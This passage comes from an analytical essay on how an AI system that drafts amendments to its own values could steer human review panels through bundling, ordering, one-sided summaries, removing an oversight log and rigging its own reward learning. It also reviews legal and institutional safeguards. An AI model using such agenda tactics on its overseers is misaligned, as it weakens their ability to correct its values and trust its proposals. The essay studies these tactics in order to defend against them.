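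Selection for approval also favours changes that reviewers actually want. But a yes vote does not show whether an amendment is better or just better presented. The more the reviewers' votes would change with extra information or a different grouping, the more presentation can influence which amendments are approved.

### When the learner can rig the lesson

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). They considered a system that learns what its goal should be while already pursuing it. If the system's actions can influence what it learns, it may steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

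"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process unriggable if the system cannot change the expected conclusion by acting differently. The system's choice of plan must not affect the probability, as estimated before it acts, of ending up with any given goal. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that it only discovers facts about the world that the system does not control. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse is also true if the range of possible worlds is rich enough.

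Nora's vote can show how rigging works. Suppose a developer lets her vote decide whether the system should put honesty or kindness first. She chooses kindness after reading a balanced summary, but honesty after reading a one-sided summary that mentions only honesty. Writing the one-sided summary takes time from the system's other work, which makes that work one point worse by either standard.

| Summary | Score if honesty comes first | Score if kindness comes first | What Nora chooses |
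|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 6 | Kindness |
| One-sided | 9 | 5 | Honesty |

If the system maximizes its score under whichever standard Nora chooses, it will write the one-sided summary and score 9 instead of 6. But that summary is the worse choice whether honesty or kindness comes first. Armstrong and colleagues proved that such systems can make decisions that are worse by every goal they might end up with.

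Tossing a fair coin to decide which of two one-sided summaries Nora reads would make the process unriggable, since honesty and kindness would each have an even chance. If the system could choose which summary went with heads, the odds would stay even, but it would still influence which summary a particular toss selected. Always giving Nora a balanced summary would be better, because her vote would then reveal a ranking she already had.

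The example assumes that the system cares about its score under the values it will have later. A system that judged everything by its current values might instead write summaries that discouraged any change. Nobody has shown that either description fits today's language models, but training for approval could reward either kind of steering.

### Reviewers whose preferences change

An uninfluenceable process needs a stable fact to discover, but reviewers' preferences may not stay fixed long enough to be one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues model a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI system acts on, so the system's actions can change them. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want.

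A summary about transparency can win Reviewer B's vote for the draft at (6,7) by making B give more weight to volunteered reasoning. If B gives it that extra weight only while reading the summary, B may soon regret the vote. But if months of such summaries make the extra weight permanent, B will approve of a change that B would have objected to beforehand.

It isn't obvious whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people with changing preferences, and each either permitted some undesirable influence or was too cautious about influencing people at all. They also found that limiting how far ahead a system plans can help, but only partly.

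Research on human choice gives some reason to expect lasting changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Reviewers may start with weak preferences about an unfamiliar rule for an AI system. If approving a change makes them like it more, asking them later whether they are satisfied will partly measure that effect.

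Kanwal and Tran also argue that asking people about their preferences can help form those preferences. Developers would have to rely on their own guesses if they didn't ask, but they can test whether different ways of asking produce different answers.

### The case for an AI drafter

Anyone who drafts amendments, whether a person or an AI system, has to decide where one change ends and another begins, which questions go together, and what order and wording to use. Honest drafters make these choices too, so the fact that an AI system made them is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

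OpenAI already addresses part of the problem in its account of the Model Spec, which advises human drafters to point out conflicts between rules where practical and explain how to resolve them. OpenAI's rule against lying, for example, includes a possible conflict with being warm, along with guidance that the assistant should be polite but stop short of white lies that amount to flattery. A drafter who followed this advice would have told Nora about both honesty and kindness.

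A capable system could do this on a larger scale. Twenty pending amendments form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, more than most panels could discuss. A model could check them all for cases like the wider power and the log, where one change makes another more dangerous. It could also write the strongest argument against each amendment, or show reviewers what several approved changes would do together.

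OpenAI's trial gives only mixed support for this hope. The automated process could handle far more responses than researchers could read, and one version examined conversations one at a time, which let the model consider subtle points in more depth. But the automated process missed that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a point that emerged in the researcher-led process. OpenAI concluded that people contributed creative reasoning that the model could not reliably replicate.

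That comparison is from August 2025, and newer models may miss less. But greater skill would not solve the problem, because finding a dangerous interaction is also the first step in exploiting it. A system that knows Gita wants the wider power only with the log can warn her about a proposal to remove the log, or delay that proposal until she has voted on the wider power.

### The experiment that is missing

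None of these studies tests whether an AI system can group or describe value changes in a way that gets people to approve ones they would otherwise reject. Fulay and colleagues came close in one respect, since their participants voted on policy proposals labeled as coming from an AI model. But the researchers studied the effects of the interview and of a display of other people's experiences, and did not vary the wording or grouping of the proposals. In OpenAI's trial, a model drafted changes to a value document, but the participants did not vote on them.

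A direct test could use four proposed changes to an AI system's values. Adopting or rejecting each change gives 16 possible results, few enough for a patient participant to rank, and the changes can be grouped in only 15 ways. A program could check every grouping, much as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' program checks every ballot, and calculate which one would lead a panel farthest from the results its members prefer.

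Researchers would then assign panels at random to different proposers. Some panels would vote on each change separately, with balanced descriptions written by people. For others, a model would choose the grouping, the descriptions or both. Comparisons with random groupings and with a human drafter would help show whether a bad result under the model's grouping came from the grouping or from the difficulty of the questions. A longer version could let the model revise its proposals after each vote.

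The model's instructions also matter. In one condition, researchers could give it a target result that most of the panel opposes, to measure what it can do. In another, they could reward it for each approval and give it no target, to see whether harmful groupings emerge from selection alone. In a third, they could ask it for a fair presentation.

To separate heresthetics from persuasion, the researchers would ask participants what they believe each change does and how they rank the results. If a different grouping changes the outcome while beliefs and rankings stay the same, the structure of the vote is responsible. Ranking all 16 results before voting might make people more alert than usual to connections between the changes, so half of the participants should rank them only after voting.

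A test of manipulation would need to do more than ask whether people accept the outcome. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, yet those who explored other people's experiences saw the process as more legitimate. That is welcome when the process is fair, but a panel could be satisfied with the procedure and still have approved a result that most of its members rank below the baseline.

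## When structuring a choice counts as manipulation

Suppose an AI system deliberately leads a panel to a result that most of its members rank below the baseline. Many people would call that manipulation, but it is hard to say exactly what the system did wrong, because every drafter has to choose dimensions, groupings and wording, and none of these choices can be neutral. Even an alphabetical list puts some options first, and a summary of a change's advantages and drawbacks has to start with one or the other. If influencing the outcome were wrong in itself, all drafting would be wrong.

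Some defenders of nudges (subtle changes in how someone presents a choice) conclude that deliberate framing is not manipulative, because some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers that a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a clerk who picked Ana's order of votes at random would have done nothing wrong, but Ana picked it because it would defeat her colleagues. The outcome is the same in both cases, so if Ana did something wrong, it must lie in how or why she chose the order.

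### A defence of strategic voting

Riker used the word "manipulation" in the title of his 1986 book, but he described heresthetics as a skill and did not condemn it. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, report that he even saw possible benefits in politicians using it to transform the political landscape. They go further and argue that democrats should welcome the possibility of manipulation. But they are defending strategic voting, and they set aside agenda setting, which they name as the other kind of manipulation, so their arguments may not cover a proposer.

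Dowding and van Hees begin with the charge that strategic voters are insincere. In the 2000 American presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore, who had a real chance of beating George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, because these people voted for Gore in order to elect him. Someone who buys beer because she can't afford champagne isn't lying about her tastes either. They prove that under plurality rule, where the option with the most first-place votes wins, voters who can gain by voting strategically can always do so in this sincere way.

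Insincere manipulation means voting for one option to help another win. In one example, the status quo wins whenever the leading alternatives tie, so a voter who wants the status quo votes for something she likes less to force a tie. Ben's vote for the roof was sincere because he wanted the roof to win. House members who backed Powell's amendment only to defeat the school bill, as some may have done, voted insincerely.

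The distinction also applies to proposers, but it is too lenient. Ana put books to the vote so that they would beat the roof and then lose, which looks insincere. A concession on record-keeping that the proposer means to take back later also looks insincere. But a proposer who tells Nora only that a change is "more honest" does want that change, and so passes the test.

Dowding and van Hees then respond to the economist Mark Satterthwaite, who argued that manipulation rewards skilled voters, wastes effort on finding out what others want, encourages people to hide their preferences, obscures politicians' voting records and makes results hard to predict. They reply that much of this harm comes from unequal information, not from strategic voting itself. In their view, the chance to vote strategically gives citizens a reason to learn how the voting rule works and what other people want, which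 is good for democracy.

Dowding and van Hees give reviewers good reason to vote strategically, but their defence works much less well for a sole proposer. A reviewer who learns that her colleagues vote strategically can do the same, but one who learns that the proposer plans two more drafts cannot submit a draft of her own. If unequal information is the real problem, an AI system that has analysed every reviewer's comments, and whose next draft nobody can predict, is a clear example. Even equal information would not be enough, because Dana, Emil and Fay knew the proposer's preferences and each other's, and still ended up with an option that all three liked less than the one they started with.

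### A proposer who says nothing false

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. We can test their answers on three proposers who never lie. The first truthfully tells Nora that a draft makes the system more honest. The second submits (6,7) to reviewers A, B and C without mentioning that (8,3) will follow. The third puts her proposals to Dana, Emil and Fay, who can foresee everything she will do.

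The political theorist Robert Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and contrary to the presumed will of its target. None of the three proposers deceives anyone, unless Nora or B draws a false conclusion from what the proposer left out. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. That definition covers the plan to submit (8,3), and probably Nora's summary, but not the plan that Dana could foresee. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that it shifts some of the burden of combating manipulation to the victims. He also thinks an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies is manipulating buyers, even if they know exactly what she is doing.

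On other accounts, manipulation bypasses or damages people's reasoning. B and Dana reason well, given what each of them knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with people's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Agenda control changes people's options but not how they decide, so by Raz's description the purest heresthetics is not manipulation.

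Nora's case fits a view the philosopher Robert Noggle defended in 1996. He held that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms, and that people can also fall short by paying too much attention to something less relevant. Honesty is relevant to Nora's decision, but kindness, which the summary left out, matters more to her.

Klenk offers a broader criterion. He calls influence manipulative if the influencer aims to be effective and does not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the target. The manipulator may intend no harm or trickery, but is indifferent to whether the target sees the relevant reasons. All three proposers meet this criterion if they chose their methods only because the methods would work.

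| | Creates a false belief | Hidden | Impairs reasoning or attention | Indifferent to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More honest" | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| (6,7), then (8,3) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The plan Dana foresees | No | No | No | Yes |

Klenk's criterion can also apply when nobody intends to manipulate. He describes website owners who let software test several designs and automatically adopt the most effective one, even if it works by exploiting users. If a developer trains an AI system on approved summaries, the system could come to mislead reviewers in much the same way.

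But the criterion may cover too much. A proposer who offers B more explanation in return for more overriding is giving B a new reason to vote yes, much as a shop does when it cuts a price. If every offer chosen for its chance of acceptance is manipulative, then much of ordinary politics is too. Klenk accepts that he must say more about what revealing reasons involves, and that his account might make all generative AI systems count as manipulative.

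He suggests asking what the influencer would have done if it had wanted to reveal reasons, and treating any departure from that as a sign of indifference. This test helps with the wider power and the log, because a proposer who wanted Gita to see her reasons would have told her that both changes were pending. It helps less with the trade between B and C, because such a proposer might have offered the same draft.

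Even if a proposer did manipulate a choice, they may not have acted wrongly. Cohen (2025) argues in *On Manipulation in Politics* that some kinds of political manipulation are not wrong at all and would still occur in a realistic utopia.

### When people's values change

Reviewing a system's values can also change the reviewers' own. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, assumes that human values are malleable. In a later post, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a value change illegitimate if something significantly impairs the person's ability to direct the process and correct its course.

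Ammann's main example is a recommender system, which influences the choices it is trying to predict and can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. An AI assistant could similarly get better at guessing what a user wants to eat by narrowing the user's tastes to burgers and fries. Ammann also lists "choice design", such as the order in which a platform shows its recommendations, as one way to weaken people's ability to correct course, so her account directly covers some heresthetic devices.

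For a review panel, this criterion concerns what people can still do after a vote. Removing the log is suspect however the proposer describes it, because its absence would make it harder to notice that the wider power was a mistake. Panels that can only approve or reject also have a weakness under this criterion. Once (8,3) is in force, A and B would both prefer the baseline, but they cannot return to it unless the proposer drafts that change. Shielding reviewers from every new consideration would not solve the problem, since *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* holds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate value changes either.

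People can keep the ability to correct course but lose the wish to use it, which is the most serious difficulty for Ammann. If B comes to care more about volunteered reasoning because of months of summaries, B may be free to reconsider at any time but never want to. A commenter on Ammann's post proposes judging a system's actions by the values a person would have had without it. This would address B's case, but the commenter concedes that it might also prevent good changes that only the system would have prompted.

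In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes doubts that anyone can yet draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. When Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, people intuitively attribute the act to Bob's free will instead of Ahmed's. Byrnes argues that this intuition treats free will as uncaused, whereas all desires have causes, including other people's helpful advice. He expects the distinction to mean less and less to an AI system as it gets better at predicting people. He also observes that humans who become good at influencing others tend to call this inspiration or leadership.

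Byrnes considers a system that gives people information and has no stake in what they end up wanting. He rejects it because nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands, and changing what people believe also affects what they want. Klenk would agree that a good adviser cares whether the listener understands. With a review panel, it might be possible to separate understanding from approval, at least roughly. A developer could test whether reviewers know what a draft does and how it interacts with other pending drafts, then reward the proposer based on their answers rather than their votes. The proposer might still choose which facts to teach, so this would reduce Byrnes's problem without solving it.

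A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists, because a general intelligence has to divide problems into parts, and the processes working on those parts could not cooperate if they kept overwriting each other's goals. The commenter admits that this argument leaves the concept undefined, and Byrnes replies that minds do not consist of such separate modules. A more modest reply to Byrnes is that some cases can be clear even if the line is blurred. Byrnes wants a concept precise enough to guide a powerful AI system that may exploit any loophole in it, but a panel can manage with rougher criteria if it knows where they fail.

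### Testing three criteria

Two cases show where some likely criteria fail. In the log case, a panel is about to let the system withhold more information, and the proposer adds the question of who may read the log. Nobody had thought of that question, and the reviewers later agree that they needed to consider it. In the split case, the proposer adds volunteered reasoning to a draft about overriding, only because a calculation shows that this will win B's vote. A good criterion would count only the split case as manipulation.

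An issue can be relevant to a choice even when someone raises it to manipulate the outcome. Depew probably raised voting qualifications to divide the supporters of direct election, but whether Black citizens could vote was plainly relevant to how the country should elect senators.

One possible criterion is whether the proposer has disclosed the alternatives it considered and the votes it expected. In the split case, this disclosure would show that the two changes pass only together, but the device would still work because B and C prefer (6,7) to the baseline. Disclosure could also make the log case look suspicious, because an honest drafter may predict votes too. A system that learned its habits from past approvals may not have considered any alternatives, so it would have none to disclose.

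A second criterion is whether the verdict stays the same under other fair descriptions of the draft. It catches Nora's case, because she approves the draft when it is described as "more honest" and rejects it when it is described as "less kind". It misses the split case if B and C understand both parts of the draft and weigh them equally, because they will then approve it under any accurate description. It may wrongly flag the log case, since reviewers might vote differently after reading a description that omits the log. Calling that description unfair would assume that the log is relevant, which is part of what the panel needs to find out.

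Testing other groupings as well would catch the split case, because both halves of that draft fail when voted on separately. It would also flag a single vote on both the wider power and the removal of the log, even though that vote protects Gita and Hal from the result they like least. If the outcome changes with the grouping, that shows the structure affected it, but not which structure was better.

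The panel could instead hear how the device worked and say whether it stands by its decision. In the log case it probably would. But in the split case B and C would probably stand by their votes too, since each got a trade they wanted, and only A, who had voted no, would object. The answer also depends on which decision the panel is judging. After (8,3), A and C would endorse the latest step, but A and B would reject the whole series of steps from the baseline.

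Endorsement is least reliable when the process has changed the reviewers' values. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person is by definition happy about it afterwards, so people should ideally make the judgement in advance. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users to regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. Explaining the device to those users would achieve nothing. Reviewers could avoid both problems by listing the relevant issues before they see any drafts. If volunteered reasoning was not on their list of issues for overriding, they would have grounds to question the proposer's addition. But their list would also omit the question of who may read the log, because nobody had thought of it yet.

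## Review rules that limit heresthetic power

A developer can restrict what a proposer does without first settling what counts as manipulation. Legislatures have long done this, mostly by limiting what may go into a single vote. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, recounts that Roman lawmakers passed unpopular laws by attaching them to popular ones until Rome banned the practice in 98 BC. In 1702 Queen Anne told the governor of New Jersey to keep unrelated matters out of the same act, because colonial assemblies had been hiding unlawful measures inside lawful ones.

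### Single-subject laws

New Jersey put a general single-subject rule into its constitution in 1844, and 43 American states had one by 1960. Eighteen of the 24 states that allow citizens' initiatives apply the rule to them. Voters can only accept or reject an initiative that a private group has drafted, so their position is much like that of a panel reviewing an AI system's drafts.

Courts use the rule to stop logrolls and riders. A logroll combines proposals that would each fail alone, as the draft at (6,7) did. A rider is an unpopular provision attached to a popular one.

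The number of subjects in a proposal, even one with a single provision, depends on how broadly they are described. Montana's Supreme Court pointed out that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could amend almost the whole state constitution and still have one subject. Florida's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in 1998, when it rejected a proposed right to choose one's health-care providers because the text protected that choice against both laws and private contracts, and a voter might want only one of these protections. An AI system could get (6,7) past a lenient court by calling its subject "care for the user", while a strict court could find two subjects in almost any draft.

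Marshfield examined the records of 63 state constitutional conventions that discussed the rule. The delegates worried mainly about disorderly statute books and about laws that benefited particular towns, companies or people. By one estimate, such special laws made up about 90% of Indiana's legislation in 1849 and 1850. Marshfield therefore argues that courts should be lenient with packages of general policy and stricter with initiatives that have a private or local benefit, such as one that legalised marijuana but let only four counties license and tax it.

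This advice also suits a review panel. Ali and colleagues showed that a proposer who can hand out transfers gets the outcome she wants under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. A ban on drafts that favour one reviewer's department would stop the drafter from using such favours as transfers. It would miss some cases, because a rule written in general terms may still affect only one department's product.

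### A subject as a set of linked questions

Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, defend a test that defines "subject" by voters' preferences rather than by its dictionary meaning. Two provisions are separate subjects if most voters have separable preferences on them. Otherwise they are one subject and may share a vote. Courts would decide this from evidence, mainly opinion polls.

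The test works well on the earlier examples. Reviewers A, B and C have separable preferences, so the test would split (6,7), and both halves would fail. Gita and Hal see the wider power and the log as linked, so those changes could stay in one vote, where they would fail. But the test permits linked questions to share a vote and does not require it, so a proposer who wanted both changes could still submit them separately.

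Hasen and Matsusaka (2010) object that splitting proposals can destroy valuable packages, in *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule*. They illustrate this with an example of three voters and two projects, stating what each voter would gain or lose.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +100 | −1 | −1 | +98 |
| Project B | −1 | +100 | −1 | +98 |
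| Both | +99 | +99 | −2 | +196 |

Each project fails 1–2 on its own, but the two together pass 2–1. The voters' preferences are separable, so the test would split the package and the group would lose a total gain of 196. However, the votes alone don't show whether a logroll is good or bad for the group. If each gain were 3 instead of 100 and each loss were 2 instead of 1, the votes would be the same, but the package would leave the group 2 points worse off.

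Cooter and Gilbert reply that the average package is what matters. People who can negotiate easily tend to reach bargains that benefit them all, but thousands of voters cannot negotiate, and the sponsors who write initiatives do not represent them. They conclude that the average logroll in an initiative is probably harmful. Hasen and Matsusaka say Cooter and Gilbert offer no evidence for this, and Marshfield agrees that researchers do not know whether good or bad outcomes are more likely.

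The argument about negotiation is more useful for a panel than for an electorate. Twelve reviewers can bargain with each other, so a package they assemble themselves is more likely to benefit them than one the proposer assembled. A developer could split every bundle the proposer submits and let the reviewers recombine the parts.

The test's other weakness is its reliance on polling. Hasen and Matsusaka expect campaigners to influence the polls with slogans such as "Same issue. Same problem." Courts have not adopted the test. A panel could ask each member whether her answer on one change depends on another, but her answer might not last. Hodge, in *Separable Preferences and Referendum Elections*, calls separable preferences rare and "sensitive to small changes".

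### How consistently judges apply the rule

People who enforce a single-subject rule may find more subjects in proposals they dislike. In *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011), Matsusaka and Hasen summarise their study of 765 votes by appellate judges in 154 cases from 1997 to 2006. They counted Democratic judges as agreeing with liberal initiatives and Republican judges as agreeing with conservative ones.

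| | Upheld when the judge agreed | Upheld when the judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient enforcement (California, Washington) | 88.3% | 80.6% |
| Strict enforcement (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% | 41.1% |

The pattern remained after controlling for the length of the measure, the level of the court and the time until the judge's next election. Five states are a small sample, and they may differ in ways other than their tests. Party labels are also crude, but that would usually make a gap like this look smaller.

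Politics alone does not determine how judges rule, though. *Does Law Matter?* (Gilbert, 2011) used surveys to estimate how many subjects each proposition contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest. Ideology also mattered, especially when the proposition was politically prominent or the law was unclear. The rule therefore seems to constrain judges in clear cases but leave them free in doubtful ones, which a skilled drafter would aim for.

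Cooter and Gilbert think their test would leave fewer doubtful cases. Matsusaka and Hasen are pessimistic in *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011) because judges and scholars have searched for decades without finding an objective test that courts apply neutrally.

### The right to divide a question

A developer can avoid defining a subject by letting any reviewer demand separate votes on the parts of a draft. Kadane notes in *On Division of the Question* that people are often said to form packages so that they can give many parties the concession they most want instead of compromising issue by issue. A right to divide means that each concession has to win a majority by itself.

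When preferences are separable, voting on each part alone lets the majority keep the popular part and drop the rider without losing anything. It also destroys logrolls, including the valuable one in the table of projects. When the questions are linked, it can do real harm, as it did to Gita, Hal and Iris.

The division has to happen before the vote. Marshfield suggests that courts split an initiative into several ballot questions instead of removing it from the ballot. Hasen and Matsusaka warn against cutting provisions after voters have approved the whole initiative, because sponsors could add sweeteners to win the vote and courts could then strike them. Value changes carry a similar risk. If the panel approved (6,7) and engineers then found the extra explanations impractical, the system would end up at (6,5), which B likes less than the baseline.

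A proposer can avoid the right to divide by writing text that cannot be split, such as one sentence that tells the system to override users more often and to explain itself at length when it does. It can also arrange a deal in which B promises to vote for more overriding and C promises to vote for more reasoning. Both changes then pass in separate votes, and the minutes do not show that they were linked. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* argues that political transparency improves when legislators put their compromises into one act instead of spreading them over several. On that view, it may be better to combine the two changes openly in one proposal than to pass them through a hidden trade.

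Separate votes also don't measure how much people care. *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) proposes giving everyone one vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add to any of them. In the example with three voters and two projects, this helps but is not enough. Voter 1 would add her bonus vote to A and voter 2 would add hers to B, which brings both projects to 2–2. Voter 3 can then use a bonus vote to defeat one project, leaving the other tied. A proposer could also weaken the scheme by including an alarming proposal that it does not expect to pass, to draw bonus votes away from the one it cares about.

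### One issue dimension at a time

Many legislatures have a germaneness rule, which requires an amendment to concern the same matter as the bill. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle explained how such rules can stabilise majority voting. If each proposal may change only one dimension, a position is stable when no single-dimension change can win a majority. Shepsle used the term "structure-induced equilibrium" for a position that is stable because of the rules.

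The baseline of (4,5) is one because it is the median on both scales. Each draft on the route to (0,6) changed both scores at once, so a one-dimension rule would have barred the first one.

The rule can also keep a panel at a position that all its members would like to leave. Suppose a developer is considering three new permissions for a system, each on a scale from 0 to 9 and currently at 0. Each of three reviewers wants a different permission at 9 and the other two at 0. A proposal to raise any one permission alone fails 1–2. Raising all three to 3 would reduce every reviewer's squared distance from their preferred position from 81 to 54, but the rule forbids drafts that change several permissions at once. A strict germaneness rule would also have kept out the question of who may read the log, which the reviewers later agreed they needed to consider.

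A proposer can evade the rule by inventing a scale. If it defines "engagement with the user" as the sum of the override and reasoning scores, the move from (4,5) to (6,7) changes only one number, from 9 to 13. Judges who cannot define a subject will find a dimension no easier to define. The developer should therefore fix the list of scales before it sees any drafts, and let the reviewers, not the proposer, add to it.

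Riker doubted in 1980 that rules could provide lasting stability, because people choose the rules too. If a majority wants an outcome that the rules forbid, it may change the rules. This is less of a worry if the panel cannot change its own procedure, but it becomes a worry again if an AI system can propose changes to the review process as well as to its own values.

A developer can allow extra dimensions but require more votes for a draft as their number grows. By Greenberg's threshold, a panel of nine would require five votes for a draft on one dimension, seven for two or three, and eight for four. This makes it harder to win by adding issues, but it also makes a bad baseline harder to replace. Supporters of a draft would claim that it touches few dimensions and opponents that it touches many, so somebody neutral has to count them. Setting a high threshold for every draft avoids the counting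 but blocks more good changes.

### A vote against the baseline

After a series of approved changes, a developer can also hold a final vote between the panel's current position and the baseline. This rule guards against drafts that each beat the previous position but together lead somewhere a majority would not have chosen.

The table below applies it to the three reviewers. Lower numbers are better, and the baseline scores 20 for A, 16 for B and 25 for C.

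| End state | A | B | C | Vote against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8,3) | 40 | 52 | 5 | Fails 1–2 |
| (0,6) | 29 | 25 | 82 | Fails 0–3 |
| (6,7) | 52 | 8 | 13 | Passes 2–1 |
| (7.9,9) | 98.8 | 15.2 | 17.2 | Passes 2–1 |

The vote rejects (8,3), where the first two drafts led, and unanimously rejects (0,6). It fails to reject (6,7), although majorities opposed both halves of that draft. It also fails to reject (7.9,9), which nearly doubles the override score and is by far A's least preferred position in the table. A proposer who knows about the final vote can look for the best position that still beats the baseline, and when two reviewers are dissatisfied, many positions do.

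The vote works better on the four options that Dana, Emil and Fay faced. A proposer who adapted her drafts got w, and one with a fixed list got x. If the last result were put to a vote against z, the original status quo, both w and x would lose. The proposer would have to settle for y, which is all she could get from a single vote.

Legislatures do something similar when they vote on the final passage of an amended bill. The House used such a vote in 1956 to reject the school aid bill after adding Powell's amendment. That case also shows how someone who wants to keep the baseline can exploit a final vote, by adding one change that most reviewers find unacceptable so that the whole series fails. Because the final vote covers all the changes together, it can also approve a bad change along with nine good ones.

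The rule depends on the baseline staying fixed. If each approved draft becomes the new baseline, (8,3) has to beat only (6,7), and the extra vote adds nothing. But a baseline that never moves will eventually describe a system nobody wants, so someone must decide when a series ends, and it should not be the proposer. Reviewers whose priorities change during the series may also approve an end state they would have rejected at the start.

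### Fixed agendas and the right to reopen

If the proposer must publish all its drafts in advance, it can't adapt them to the votes. This protects reviewers only if they use the drafts to look ahead, since short-sighted voters choosing among w, x, y and z would still end up with w. Gita would also have known from the published drafts that a proposal to remove the log was coming.

With a fixed list, the proposer cannot correct a draft after a reviewer finds a problem with it. Allowing corrections in emergencies would solve this, but the proposer might then invent emergencies. A fixed list also lets the proposer commit to a threat, which in some decisions gets her more than adapting would.

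A right to reopen approved changes works in the other direction, by letting any reviewer call a vote on restoring an earlier position or on a change of her own. After (8,3), A and B would have returned to the baseline at once. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) gives a reason to let reviewers raise single questions. Candidates offer bundles of policies and each citizen has one vote, so policy on a particular issue can drift far from what most citizens want. An initiative lets citizens vote on that issue separately. This is a theoretical argument about elections, but reviewers who can only accept or reject drafts have the same problem.

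The right to reopen cannot settle a majority cycle. If A and B restored the baseline, B and C could immediately bring back (6,7), which they prefer, and the panel might never finish. Developers can limit this cycling by letting reviewers reopen approved changes freely while making the proposer wait before it resubmits a rejected one. A proposer could also make its changes hard to reverse, which this rule does not address.

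### Who writes the descriptions and chooses the groups

A developer can limit framing by having someone other than the proposer describe each draft amendment. That person needs to work from the amendment's text, since a rewrite of the proposer's summary would repeat its omissions. The proposer can still put favourable words into the amendment itself, and an independent summary then has to quote or explain them.

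A reviewer who is independent of the proposer can still have a stake in the outcome. In many states, an official decides first whether an initiative has a single subject, and Marshfield notes that these officials often oppose initiatives because the initiatives threaten policies they support. An employee who wants a product to ship on time might, for a similar reason, describe a safety amendment selectively.

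Giving reviewers rival descriptions means they don't have to rely on one writer to be neutral. Competing frames tend to weaken each other, and Marshfield reports evidence that competition also helps people with complicated proposals. In 1988 Californians voted on five conflicting initiatives about car insurance, one of them 122 pages long. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters on election day. Proposition 103, the one that favoured consumers, had the support of 72.5% of voters who understood the measures, 73% of uninformed voters who used a well-known shortcut, such as an interest group's recommendation, and 26% of uninformed voters without a shortcut.

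Lupia did not assign shortcuts at random, so people who used them may have differed in other ways. The close match is still good evidence that voters don't need to master a complex text to vote as informed people do. But the insurers, lawyers and consumer groups in California already had reasons to fight each other. A developer would usually have to appoint an opponent and give them time to find the strongest case against a draft.

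Marshfield concludes that voters can judge compound proposals because a yes vote shows that a majority prefers the package to the status quo. This is reasonable for a single statewide vote but less reassuring for a series of votes, since a majority also preferred every step on the way to (0,6) to the status quo it replaced.

Assigning changes to groups at random prevents the proposer from choosing the groups, and nobody has to judge which changes belong together. Random division usually does somewhat better than one large bundle, but it can separate linked questions. If each change goes to one of four groups at random, two linked changes have a 75% chance of being voted on separately. The proposer also still decides what the changes are. It could fill the list with harmless and popular changes so that most groups are likely to pass, which could let an unpopular change through in whichever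 group it landed.

### What the proposer knows about the reviewers

Jones and colleagues gave their manipulator complete information about everyone's opinions. A developer can withhold much of that information, for instance by announcing only whether a draft passed. Suppose the panel rejects (6,5) and (4,7) separately. A proposer that sees the votes can infer that C supported one and B the other, and that combining them is likely to work. If it is told only that both failed, it cannot tell whether they had different supporters, the same one or none.

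Hiding reviewers' views from the drafter makes it harder to add dimensions, design bundles and adapt later drafts. It does much less against one-sided wording, which can work on reviewers the proposer knows nothing about. It also withholds comments that would help an honest drafter as much as a manipulative one. Some information still gets out, because each result reveals a little about the reviewers' views, reviewers may have published those views elsewhere, and a developer who trains the next version on approved drafts passes on what the panel likes.

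### Letting reviewers talk first

Discussion might remove the cycles that a proposer exploits. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Participants ranked policy options before and after deliberating.

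For each set of rankings, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that made the largest share of participants single-peaked, and compared that share before and after deliberation. The share tended to rise, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The rise was not just a result of more people agreeing on the best option, since that agreement did not generally increase.

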